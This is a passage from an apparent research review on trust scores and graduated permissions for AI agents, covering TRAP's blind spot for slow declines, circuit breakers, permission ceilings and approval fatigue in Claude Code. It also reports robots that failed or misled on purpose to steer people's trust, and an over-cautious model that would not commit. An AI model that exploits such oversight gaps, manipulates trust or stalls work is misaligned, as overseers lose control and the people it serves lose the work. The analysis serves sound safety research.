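An agent with an anomaly at every 80th action, a rate of 1.25%, would therefore keep returning to its starting score. Even with an anomaly at every 22nd action, a rate of 4.5%, its score would never fall below 0.307, and *AGENTCAP* isolates an agent only below 0.3. Yet four anomalies in a row would isolate an agent that had just completed thousands of normal actions. The rule responds much more to clusters of anomalies than to their average rate. This helps when an attacker takes control and causes several bad actions in quick succession, but it can leave an agent running despite regular anomalies.

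The sample policy for a bank requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single anomaly stops an agent from making payments. The system also counts every refused request as an anomaly. If an agent with a score of 0.56 tries to make two ordinary payments, the system refuses both because the score is too low, and lowers it to 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent is therefore isolated after one real anomaly and two legitimate requests. The designers could prevent this by not counting refusals that result only from a low score.

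The test of 23 settings mentioned earlier mainly shows how much an agent's outcome depends on the size of each cut to its score. An agent that starts at 0.8 survives nine anomalies in a row if each cuts its score by 10%, but none if each cuts it by 70%. All 23 settings allowed the legitimate request in each trial, but with only one such request per trial, the test can't show how often a setting would restrict a good agent over months of work.

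A shop can use its costs to decide how quickly to demote an agent that handles refunds. Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of refunds wrong, but a faulty update would make it wrong half the time. Each error costs $40, and a review costs $2 and catches every error. Without review, errors cost an average of $0.40 per refund if the agent is sound and $20 if it is faulty. Reviewing its refunds therefore wastes $1.60 each time if it is sound and saves $18 if it is faulty. The shop should demote the agent, so that its refunds are reviewed, once the chance of a fault is above about 8%.

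If the shop initially puts that chance at 1%, one wrong refund raises it to 34%, so immediate demotion makes sense. But three correct refunds under review then lower it to 6%, and the shop can restore the agent's level. Quick demotion therefore doesn't always require slow recovery, which makes more sense when a fault appears only occasionally or when somebody may be controlling the agent and waiting for the restrictions to end.

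### Sudden revocation and ceilings

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which a good reputation reduces oversight but an agent's permissions also depend on the kind of task. For routine tasks with reversible results, an agent can have standing permissions based on its reputation or a safety certificate. For high-stakes work, it gets permission only when needed and for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate.

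They also propose automatic circuit breakers. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, software cancels the agent's active permissions throughout the delegation chain. If the refund agent tripped a breaker, the fraud checker and the photograph reader would also lose the access they had received through it. This limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it can leave work half finished. The shop might have marked a refund as paid without sending the money, so it needs a way to complete or reverse interrupted work.

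A breaker that depends on reputation gives competitors a reason to send false complaints, since a burst of them could stop an agent's work at once. Tomašev and colleagues separately suggest slowing changes in reputation so that tasks don't bounce between agents. This would make false complaints less effective but also delay the response to a real attack. The shop could trip the breaker on direct evidence, such as an attempt to read customers' passwords, and let other companies' reports affect the score more slowly.

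Some limits should stay in place no matter how high the score is. Zhang and Zhang argue that a system may base authority on performance "only if it also fixes a bound that no performance can move". A record of good work shows competence, but not resistance to attack. The refund agent could get 10,000 refunds right and still obey a hidden instruction in the next customer's email.

The shop should therefore base the ceiling on how much it could lose if an attacker controlled the agent, not on the agent's ordinary error rate. At level 3, an attacker could send 200 refunds of $500 in a day, for a loss of $100,000. A ceiling of $2,000 a day on unapproved refunds would limit the loss to that amount, whether the agent's score was 0.6 or 0.99. If honest refunds often exceed the ceiling, though, employees will have to spend time approving the rest.

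### Automatic, advisory or fixed permissions

Designers disagree about whether software should change an agent's permissions by itself.

| Design | Who raises authority | Who lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| *AGENTCAP* | Software | Software |
| AWS | Software | Software |
| *SAFEFLOW* | A second language model | A second language model |
| Weber and Taneja | A person, once the record is good enough | Software |
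| Sato | A person, on the software's recommendation | A person, or software in mild cases |

The main advantage of automatic changes is speed. The faulty refund agent that gets half of its 200 daily refunds wrong costs the shop about $500 an hour until somebody intervenes. A program like the one Nipu and colleagues describe, which rechecks permissions at every step, can restrict the agent without waiting for a person. It can also require a minimum score for a particular layer of trust, so that good scores in other layers don't make up for unreliable statements.

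Speed matters much less for promotion. If an employee takes a day to approve a deserved promotion, the shop pays for at most 200 unnecessary reviews, or $400. A mistaken promotion could cost ten times as much in a day. The manager may also know something that the score doesn't reflect, for example that a holiday sale next week will bring unusual orders.

Supporters of automatic promotion can reply that a manager's approval may add very little. A company with 50 agents and ten skills each would have 500 levels to review, and busy managers may accept every recommendation. People also react to an agent's record without a formula. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. A score can at least weigh that mistake against the agent's successes the same way every time.

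Sato's IETF draft takes the advisory approach. To be recommended for more authority, an agent must score high on all five measures, with none declining, and have had no strongly negative event in the past 30 days. A person must then sign the recommendation and issue a new credential, and operators can't turn this requirement off. Unlike a threshold, the signature makes somebody accountable for the decision.

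The draft lets operators automate reductions in authority only at the lowest level of urgency. More urgent reductions, including those that follow a serious violation, have to wait for a person. This seems backwards, since delay does the most damage in the most urgent cases. A safer rule would cut authority at once and let a person restore it.

The draft requires a person to approve any increase in the limits of an agent's credential, but software can decide access within those limits. Operators can write policies that check an agent's scores at every request. In one example, an agent may read sensitive health data only if it scores at least 0.75 for self-assessment and 0.70 for judgment. An agent whose scores rise can therefore gain access without anyone's approval, provided its existing credential already covers that access.

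Other researchers want permissions to follow the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers base permissions on the current task instead of a lasting agent identity. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) presents IntentCap, a system that builds each permission from the user's request, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions and the running environment. Each source can fill in only certain parts of the permission, and the result can narrow what the user allowed but never widen it. If the refund agent is handling a complaint about one broken vase, it needs only that customer's order. A good record doesn't give it a reason to see other orders, and an attacker can't use access the agent doesn't have.

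This is a strong argument against giving trusted agents broad access, but it doesn't settle when the shop should review their work. Suppose two agents need the same permission to pay for the broken vase, but one gets 1% of refunds wrong and the other gets 20% wrong. The shop has good reason to review only the second agent's refunds. A rule that didn't account for their records would either waste employees' time on the reliable agent or let the unreliable one pay too many false claims.

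A system can let the task determine which records and tools the agent needs, let the user set the most it may do, and let the trust score determine how much it may do alone within those limits. Zhang and Zhang express this as *P* = *P*ₚ ∩ *B*, where *P*ₚ is the set of actions that the software proposes to allow and *B* is the user's ceiling. The agent gets only the actions in both sets. They accept gradually giving the agent more permissions below the ceiling and object only to letting its performance raise the ceiling.

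*AGENTCAP* makes trust one of seven conditions for a permission, so even an agent with a perfect trust score can't pay a recipient whose details come only from an untrusted document. In tests on 949 attacks, the system reduced the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 33% to zero. The tests covered all the conditions together, so the trust score's share of that improvement is unknown.

Whether software should promote an agent below the ceiling without anyone's approval depends on how much the shop could lose before it noticed a mistake. If small refunds are limited to a total of $200 a day and the shop checks a sample every evening, software can reasonably promote the agent to level 2, because a mistaken promotion would cost at most $200 before the first check. Level 3 puts far more money at risk, so a manager should approve that promotion, but software should still be able to reverse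 it immediately.

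## What tests show when an agent gets worse

Software can reverse a mistaken promotion only if its rule detects that the agent is doing badly. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues tested how quickly their policy, TRAP, reacts when a simulated agent gets worse. It reacted at once to a sudden decline but almost never to a slow one.

### How TRAP sets a level

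At regular intervals, TRAP combines three numbers between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Trust and stability describe the agent, and risk describes its current circumstances. The first score places the agent at one of six levels of authority, from 0 (least) to 5 (most).

| Level | Readiness that supports it | Readiness needed for promotion to the next level |
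|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.80 or more | None |

At each later interval, TRAP goes through three steps in order.

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level that the new score supports, unless its level is already that low.
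2. Otherwise, if readiness is high enough for promotion, the reading counts towards one. Three such readings in a row raise the agent by one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count starts again from zero.

No agent can earn level 5, because promotion requires a score of 0.85 and the formula never gives more than 0.80. Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds without fitting them to data. They also attached no permissions to the levels, so an organization would have to decide what an agent may do at each one.

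### A sudden decline

The test used 100 simulated records, each 100 intervals long. In each record, trust and stability drift randomly for 40 intervals, then drop as risk jumps. Conditions stay poor for 20 intervals and improve over the last 40. With values in the middle of the simulated ranges, trust falls from 0.675 to 0.375, stability falls from 0.75 to 0.575, and risk rises from 0.225 to 0.725. Readiness therefore falls from 0.518 to 0.215, and TRAP moves the agent from level 3 straight to level 1.

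Shihab and colleagues ran five policies on the same records. One never changes an agent's level, one applies TRAP's rule to trust alone, and one applies it to risk alone. The symmetric policy uses TRAP's readiness score but requires three readings in a row for demotions as well as promotions. For a demotion, each reading must be more than 0.05 below the bottom of the agent's level, and the agent drops only one level at a time.

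| Policy | Intervals until first demotion | Intervals from start of recovery to first promotion | Promotions granted during the decline | Promotions during recovery with trust below 0.60 | Level changes per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | None | None | None | None | 0 |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.13 | 1% | 51% | 3.2 |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.28 | 24% | 80% | 6.1 |
| Symmetric | 2 | 17.14 | 0% | 48% | 3.5 |
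| TRAP | 0 | 10.72 | 0% | 56% | 3.0 |

TRAP demoted the agent in the same interval as the decline, while the symmetric policy took two intervals longer. TRAP also granted its first promotion 37.5% sooner once conditions improved, but that lead came from about a third of the records. In 65 of the 99 records where both policies promoted the agent again, they did so at the same time.

The faster promotion is less of an advantage than it seems. Both policies require the same readings for a promotion, so TRAP can promote an agent first only if it has left that agent at a lower level. Suppose readiness settles at 0.18. TRAP puts the agent at level 0, but the symmetric policy stops at level 1 because it demotes further only for readings below 0.15. TRAP's agent then has to reach only 0.25 for its first promotion, which takes it to level 1, where the symmetric policy had kept its agent.

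More than half of TRAP's promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60. This can happen because readiness is a weighted sum, so lower risk can make up for low trust. If risk falls from 0.725 to 0.40, readiness rises by 0.065, as much as it would if trust rose by 0.13. An organization that wanted trust to recover first would need to set a separate minimum for trust, which Shihab and colleagues did not test.

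The tests varied one setting at a time. Requiring four readings for a promotion instead of two delayed the first promotion from 9.48 intervals to 11.74. Raising the margin above the level's upper edge from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed it from 9.18 to 12.57. Changing the demotion threshold between 0.05 and 0.15 made no difference, and TRAP demoted agents at once under every setting. Readiness fell by 0.31 on average, about twice the largest threshold, so these runs can't show which threshold is best.

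### A slow decline

TRAP demotes an agent only when its readiness falls quickly, no matter how low it gets. If the decline from 0.518 to 0.215 were spread evenly over five intervals instead of happening in one, each drop would be about 0.06, too small to trigger a demotion.

| Interval | Readiness | Level the score supports | TRAP's level | Symmetric policy's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 0.518 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
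| 1 | 0.457 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.397 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.215 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The symmetric policy demotes the agent at interval 4, after three readings below 0.45, and again at interval 7, after three below 0.30. TRAP leaves it at level 3 indefinitely. An agent's readiness could fall from 0.80, the highest possible score, to −0.20, the lowest, in eleven equal steps, and TRAP would not demote it.

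Shihab and colleagues spread the same declines over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. Recovery began 20 intervals after the decline started, and they counted how many of those 20 intervals the agent spent at a higher level than its score supported.

| Length of the decline | TRAP | Symmetric | Never changes | Records in which TRAP demoted the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 100 of 100 |
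| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 | 4 of 100 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 | 0 of 100 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 0 of 100 |

The four demotions happened in records where chance variation made one step larger than 0.10. For the two slowest declines, TRAP did slightly worse than a policy that never changes an agent's level, because it had promoted five agents before the decline and never demoted them. Contrary to what Shihab and colleagues predicted, TRAP's figure is lower for longer declines, but only because the score takes longer to fall below the agent's level.

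How often the shop updates the score also affects how TRAP treats a sudden fault. If stability and risk stay the same, trust has to fall by more than 0.20 in one interval to lower readiness by more than 0.10. A beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.95 never falls by more than about 0.17 after one failure, and after a long record it falls by less than 0.05. TRAP would therefore treat even a sudden fault as a slow decline if the shop updated the score after every refund. With daily updates, the same fault could lower trust from 0.91 to about 0.50 in one interval and trigger a demotion. A step rule like the one in *AGENTCAP*, which cuts a score of 0.8 to 0.56 after one anomaly, would trigger a demotion immediately.

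Shihab and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a second trigger that demotes an agent when its readiness is too low for its level, however slowly its readiness fell. The trigger's design would matter, because the symmetric policy has such a trigger and still left agents with too much authority for about half of the 20 intervals. Dropping the agent straight to the level its score supports would help. In the worked example, the agent would then reach level 1 at interval 4 instead of interval 7.

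The design by Nipu and colleagues avoids the problem because it ends a permission as soon as trust falls below the permission's threshold, even if the decline is slow. But an agent whose trust stays close to the threshold may keep losing and regaining the permission.

### Agents in the same condition at different levels

TRAP can also place two agents at different levels when their trust, stability and risk are identical. Some of the same researchers measured this in an earlier study by simulating histories that took different routes to the same final condition. In each of the 50 conditions they examined, the highest and lowest levels were three apart. For example, with trust at 0.68, stability at 0.76 and risk at 0.16, which gives a readiness of 0.536, one agent was at level 0 and another was at level 3. The gap could be larger, because an agent can also reach that condition at level 4,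 but the simulated histories didn't include such a case.

The researchers' first attempt had found no gap because none of its simulated histories reached the final condition at level 3.

Part of the gap would close by itself. If readiness stayed at 0.536, the agent at level 0 would reach level 1 within three intervals and level 2 within six. It would stop there because level 3 requires a score of 0.55. The other agent would stay at level 3. An agent that had earned level 4 and then declined slowly would keep that level, two above the agent that started at level 0.

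An agent's history should have some effect on how far it is trusted, which is why a record is kept. If two refund agents each get today's 20 claims right, the shop has good reason to trust the one with 1,000 earlier successes more than the one that had a serious fault last week. The readiness score can already reflect that difference because it includes trust. But TRAP also carries over an agent's previous level, which is harder to defend because an agent that has been getting worse can end up with more authority than one that has been improving. An agent whose readiness fell from 0.72 to 0.536 stays at level 4, while one whose readiness rose from 0.20 to 0.536 stops at level 2.

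A limited dependence on history can still be useful. The gap between AWS's promotion and demotion thresholds also makes an agent's tier depend on its history, but lets the agent keep at most one extra tier. TRAP has no such limit on the way down. Shihab and colleagues suggest that a carried level could fade while conditions are stable, much as *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* moves old trust scores towards neutral. They haven't tested that either.

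### What a simulation can prove

In the TRAP experiments, a program generated the trust, stability and risk figures at random without running any agents, and all 100 records came from one setup. The results therefore can't show how often real agents decline slowly or how much damage they do while declining. Shihab and colleagues also did not test declines that happen in stages, repeat, or alternate with recovery.

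The simulation is more convincing about TRAP's weakness than about its strengths. TRAP doesn't react to slow declines because of how its rule works, so the same problem would affect any agent whose readiness falls in small enough steps. TRAP reacts quickly to sudden declines, but this is useful only if the trust score falls when a real agent gets worse.

The measure of excess authority compares the agent's level with the level that its readiness score supports, so it can't detect a decline that the score misses. If the refund agent started to misread dates but its readiness score didn't drop, the agent would keep its level and the test would show no excess authority. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is not an independent safety outcome. They connect this to circular evaluation, in which a system's own judgments help decide whether it has succeeded, and some of them have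 proposed a separate method to control it.

Counting intervals also measures cost poorly. Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises steadily from 1% to 50% over 20 days, with 200 refunds a day and a loss of $40 per error. Errors cost $276 on the first day of the decline and $4,000 on the last, but each day counts as one interval of excess authority. The count also leaves out the cost of too little authority, so a policy that kept every agent at level 0 would get a perfect result.

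Excessive caution was harmful in the games in *Trust Between AI Agents*. The model Gemini Flash constantly checked its partners and almost never committed to a decision. The penalty for indecision caused 99% of its deaths in the game. A fair test of a trust rule would include penalties like this one.

Nipu and colleagues also support their design with proofs and simulated numbers. The average trust in their simulation came within 0.007 of the value their formula predicted, which confirms the algebra but is little evidence of how real agents behave. They prove that their software revokes risky permissions when an agent seems cooperative but its statements become unreliable. The proof assumes that the trust value for reliability has already fallen. The harder question is whether a program would detect that a language model had started to make confident mistakes, and they assume that each layer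 has an informative check.

A test can also become circular when the same language model writes the test data and judges the results. *MI9* (2025), a system for supervising agents while they run, used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write the records of agents' behaviour and to evaluate the system's performance. Its designers hid the correct labels from the judge, and they note that generating records lets them include failures that are hard to find in real logs. But the model may mostly generate the kinds of failure that it can easily recognise. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), which reviews how engineers build and test agents, notes that models acting as judges tend to favour their own output, and that replacing the judge can change which model ranks first.

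### Competitions with money as the measure

The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) competitions, held every year from 2006 to 2008, avoided this circularity by measuring success in simulated money. Each competing program ran a business that valued paintings. In 2006, clients paid $100 per valuation, and programs with more accurate valuations attracted more clients. Each program was more accurate for some artistic eras than others, so it could buy a competitor's opinion for $10 or a report on a competitor's reliability for $1. Either could be false. The program with the most money at the end won, so a program gained nothing from a trust score that looked good but led to bad purchases.

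The 2006 competition attracted 17 entries. In *The ART of IAM*, Teacy, Huynh and colleagues describe how their program, IAM, won with 28% more profit than the runner-up. IAM estimated how accurate each competitor's opinions were and bought mainly from the one good source it found. It bought no reputation reports, because they were numbers with no agreed meaning and, with only five programs in a game, IAM could soon judge the other four from its own experience.

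Hardly anyone else bought reports either. The finalist that spent the most on them used 1.2% of its budget. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) says the designers built the testbed mainly to evaluate defences against biased reports, so the 2006 final provided little evidence about those defences. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) considers the testbed unsuitable for comparing how well trust models withstand different unfair-rating attacks.

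An accounting error may also have affected the 2006 result. All five finalists supplied more opinions than they were paid for. With full payment, IAM would still have won, but by 4% instead of 28%, and the program Joey would have moved from last place to third. Teacy and colleagues could not tell whether the testbed or the programs caused the discrepancy, and do not claim the alternative ranking is correct.

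Carbo and Molina (2015), in *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, tested whether the winners would stay ahead against different opponents. They reran each year's game, replaced the last-place program with a copy of the winner, and repeated this until the mix of programs settled.

| Year | Official winner | Program with the most copies at the end | Its share of the places |
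|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | IAM | Joey | 5 of 5 |
| 2007 | IAM2 | artgente | 10 or 11 of 16 |
| 2008 | uno2008 | connected | 7 or 8 of 11 |

All three official winners lost their lead. They did well against varied opponents but poorly against copies of themselves. The rankings changed most in 2007, when artgente had officially finished sixth. In the other two years, the new rankings were close to the official ones. Carbo and Molina conclude that a program's performance depends on its opponents and on how the game is set up, and they recommend using their method alongside ordinary competitions.

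The 2008 competition came closest to testing what happens when an agent gets worse, because it let programs' expertise change during a game. But a program's total earnings depend on many skills, including pricing and choosing whom to ask, so they don't show how quickly it detected that a reliable source had gotten worse.

### Trials on working language-model agents

Trials in 2026 have begun to use working agents, but they have mostly not tested slow decline. *DynaTrust* used a beta-based score to isolate agents in four multi-agent systems, and tested only agents that turned bad suddenly. It judged success by planted labels and software tests rather than by the score itself. *AGENTCAP* and *SAFEFLOW* also used real models, but tested the trust rule together with other defences.

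*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) gives each proposed action its own trust score. The agent's stated confidence, adjusted for how often such confidence has been justified in the past, makes up 30% of the score, and checks run when the action is proposed make up the other 70%. The designers tested the method with several language models on medical, financial and factual questions and measured how much it reduced harmful actions. Such a score can stop a bad action, but the trial did not use a lasting record to expand or restrict what an agent may do on its own.

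*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) addresses slow decline more directly, testing how well four existing monitors detect drift during an agent's task. One monitor was good at detecting a particular kind of unsafe run, but only because it also raised alarms on most harmless runs. If a shop demoted its agent after every such alarm, employees would soon be reviewing nearly everything. These monitors raise alarms but don't set autonomy levels, so the test doesn't show the benefits or drawbacks of a demotion rule.

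Researchers also lack a shared test. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, finds that experiments on agent networks often measure only speed, cost or resistance to a single attack. It calls for common tests whose measures include how well trust scores respond to new evidence and how long a withdrawn permission takes to stop working everywhere.

A shop could run a small test with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Suppose its usual model gets 1% of them wrong and a weaker model gets 50% wrong. Sending a tenth of the claims to the weaker model would raise the error rate to 5.9%. In one run, the shop could switch every claim to the weaker model at once, and in another, it could increase the weaker model's share by a few percentage points a day. It could then add up the cost of wrong refunds and employees' reviews under each demotion rule. Because the shop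 knows the correct outcomes, it could measure the losses even if the trust score didn't reflect the decline.

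## Measuring a person's trust instead

The trust scores described so far estimate how well an agent works. Other research, mostly in robotics, estimates how much a person trusts the agent, and the agent takes more or less initiative accordingly. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most research on trust in robotics concerns people's trust in robots rather than robots' trust in others.

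The two quantities can differ. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) defines over-trust as believing that an agent is better at a task than you are when it is actually worse, and under-trust as the reverse. For example, an employee of the shop who judges 90% of damage claims correctly over-trusts an agent if they believe it does better than that when it actually does worse.

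| Agent's actual accuracy | What the employee believes it is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | The employee leaves claims to the agent, which gets 20 in 100 wrong instead of 10 |
| 98% | 85% | The employee handles claims by hand and gets 10 in 100 wrong instead of 2 |

A system that followed the employee's trust alone would give the worse agent more freedom than the better one.

### Interruptions as a sign of distrust

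Asking people how much they trust an agent interrupts their work, so researchers look for signs of trust instead. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists methods that use brain activity, skin conductance or eye movements. Most of these need special equipment, but any system can record when a person intervenes.

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, called the task of estimating someone else's trust in you the inverse trust problem. Their program adds up the results of an operator's commands:

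trust = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is 1 if the robot finishes a command and −1 if the operator interrupts it, and the weight *w*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the event matters. When the total reaches 5, the robot keeps its current way of working. When the total falls to −5, the robot tries another way and starts a new total.

They tested the program on a simulated vehicle that could choose among 20 speeds and 20 distances to keep from obstacles. They ran 500 trials with each of three simulated operators. With a hurried operator, which usually interrupted slow journeys, the vehicle settled on speeds of at least 3.5 metres per second. With one that usually interrupted after collisions, it kept at least 0.4 metres from obstacles. In a follow-up, *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (2014), the program also learned from earlier trials, which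 cut the average number of behaviours it tried with the hurried operator from 20.3 to 1.6.

The program measures what an operator tolerates, which may not be good work. The hurried operator ignored 95% of collisions, so the vehicle sometimes settled on a distance of only 0.1 metres. The thresholds are also lenient. If every command has a weight of 1, a behaviour that the operator interrupts 40% of the time still has an 88% chance of reaching 5 before −5.

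### Following trust from moment to moment

OPTIMo, a model that Anqi Xu developed with Gregory Dudek at McGill University, estimates trust as a number between 0 and 1. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, a doctoral thesis, describes how it works. Every three seconds, the program goes through these steps:

1. It predicts how the person's trust has changed. Trust usually rises while the robot works and falls when it fails.
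2. It checks the prediction against what the person did. Taking over the controls suggests low or falling trust. The person can also press a button to report gaining or losing trust, and rates the robot between sessions.
3. It updates the probability of each possible level of trust and uses the result as the starting point for the next prediction.

The program fits its settings to each person. For one participant, three seconds of good work raised trust by 0.0064, while three seconds of continued failure lowered it by 0.0089. Step rules for scoring agents often also subtract more for failure than they add for success, but here the difference reflects how a person reacted.

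Xu tested the model on 21 people, mostly robotics experts, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads, forest paths and coastlines. The model learned from each person's first five sessions and predicted their trust ratings in the other five. Its typical error was 0.16, or 0.12 for a version that updated once per session. The predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants, but with five ratings per person, only a strong correlation would be significant.

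In a second study, with 46 people, the robot slowed down and steered more smoothly when the model detected a loss of trust, partly to prompt the person to step in. Participants trusted a version that slowed by 20% more than one that didn't react at all. They trusted a version that slowed by 40% least of the three, and many found it frustratingly slow.

### Planning around a person's trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot consider how its actions would change a person's trust when it planned them. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when something important is hidden. The hidden quantity was the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

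The robot had to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for something, the person could let it continue or take the object instead.

| Object | Points if the robot succeeds | Points if the robot fails | Points if the person takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The researchers learned from 222 online participants how the robot's successes and failures changed trust, and how trust affected the decision to step in. In the resulting plan, the robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last, since people let it move the bottles even if they trusted it little. A comparison robot that did not account for trust took the glass first.

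The researchers then tested both robots, which never failed, with 201 people online and 20 in person. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot planned around trust. In person, they never took the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The order of the objects alone may explain the benefit, since the study didn't test a robot that always started with the bottles without estimating trust.

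The plan changes if the robot is bad at the task. Suppose it has a 90% chance of dropping the glass. Letting it try loses 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in, and too much trust becomes the problem. In simulations of this case, the robot reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If the person didn't, the robot dropped the bottles on purpose to make the person more likely to take the glass.

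Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues had lowered the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3, so failing on purpose lost little reward. They did not test this version with people.

### Detecting over-trust

A simpler way to correct over-trust is to warn the person. In Okamura and Yamada's online experiment, people guided a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or check a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% of the time in a storm, when people who checked the photographs themselves were right about 86% of the time.

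The program treated a person as over-trusting the drone if, at least twice in three checkpoints, they chose its inspection when checking by hand would have been better. It then gave one of four warnings. Of 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included in the results.

| Warning | Checked by hand in good weather | Checked by hand in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
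| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Everyone could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability, but people who got no warning barely changed their behaviour in the storm. The most effective message was "This choice might not be a good idea." People who saw it were significantly better at telling potholes from intact road than people who got no warning, although the differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance.

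The shop could use a similar rule. If spot checks show that the agent has become less accurate on foreign orders, but an employee keeps approving them as readily as before, the software could warn the employee at the next approval.

### When the robot misreads the person

All these methods can misjudge a person's trust. A person may interrupt a robot only because their plans have changed, which Floyd and colleagues assume is rare. In Xu's larger study, OPTIMo's predictions were right 73% of the time about whether people would take over, but only 58% of the time about whether they would report gaining, losing or keeping trust.

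In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022), a simulated robot learned how far to trust its own reading of the user. It could go beyond a literal request when it judged that it understood the user's needs. As its ability to read the user declined, it took less initiative, but the user's satisfaction stayed high. A refund agent could likewise suggest a replacement if it has usually guessed customers' wishes correctly, and otherwise do only what the customer asked.

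This score concerns one of the robot's own skills, so the robot can test it against what users turn out to want. Its estimate of a user's trust is harder to test, because nobody can observe trust directly.

### Growing approval: evidence or habit?

Users of coding agents now show trust, or something that looks like it, many times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code long asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that users let the agent work without approval more often as they gained experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

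These figures are consistent with growing trust based on evidence. Experienced users may have learned that they don't need to approve every step and can watch for trouble instead. But according to the study, some users may simply have changed the default settings to suit their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the share of automatic approval even if nobody's trust had changed.

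The evidence of habit is stronger among people who still approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they haven't stopped judging its work altogether. Because most individual commands are harmless, a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

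To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Fifty harmless commands are some evidence that the next will be harmless, but they can't make a clearly dangerous command safe. Most testers who approved the dangerous command had probably stopped reading, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to support a change to its product.

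If 5% of the shop's refunds were wrong and its employees lost attention as the testers did, the share of refunds they rejected would fall from 0.85% to 0.25%, and a trust score based on rejections would rise. An estimate of the employees' trust would also be misleading, because the program would count every approval as a sign of trust, including those given without reading.

In August 2026, Anthropic began changing the default for many users so that a separate program checks each action and blocks risky ones. The agent's freedom then depends on what it tries to do instead of how readily its user approves. In the same experiment, the program caught 89% of the dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

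### Seeking trust without deserving it

The main objection to basing autonomy on a person's trust is that an agent can gain freedom by seeming trustworthy. Mirsky and colleagues warn that language-model agents can sound confident, warm and empathetic without being competent. People may also trust an agent because it agrees with them. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the 12 participants trusted a robot most, and accepted more of its recommendations, when it adopted their preferences. This trust is useful if the preferences are sound, but a refund agent could also win an employee's trust by repeating the employee's mistakes.

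A robot that reasons about trust can also mislead people. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot deliberately unbalanced a pendulum it was controlling with a person. People became more involved, and their answers suggested they had misunderstood what the robot was trying to do.
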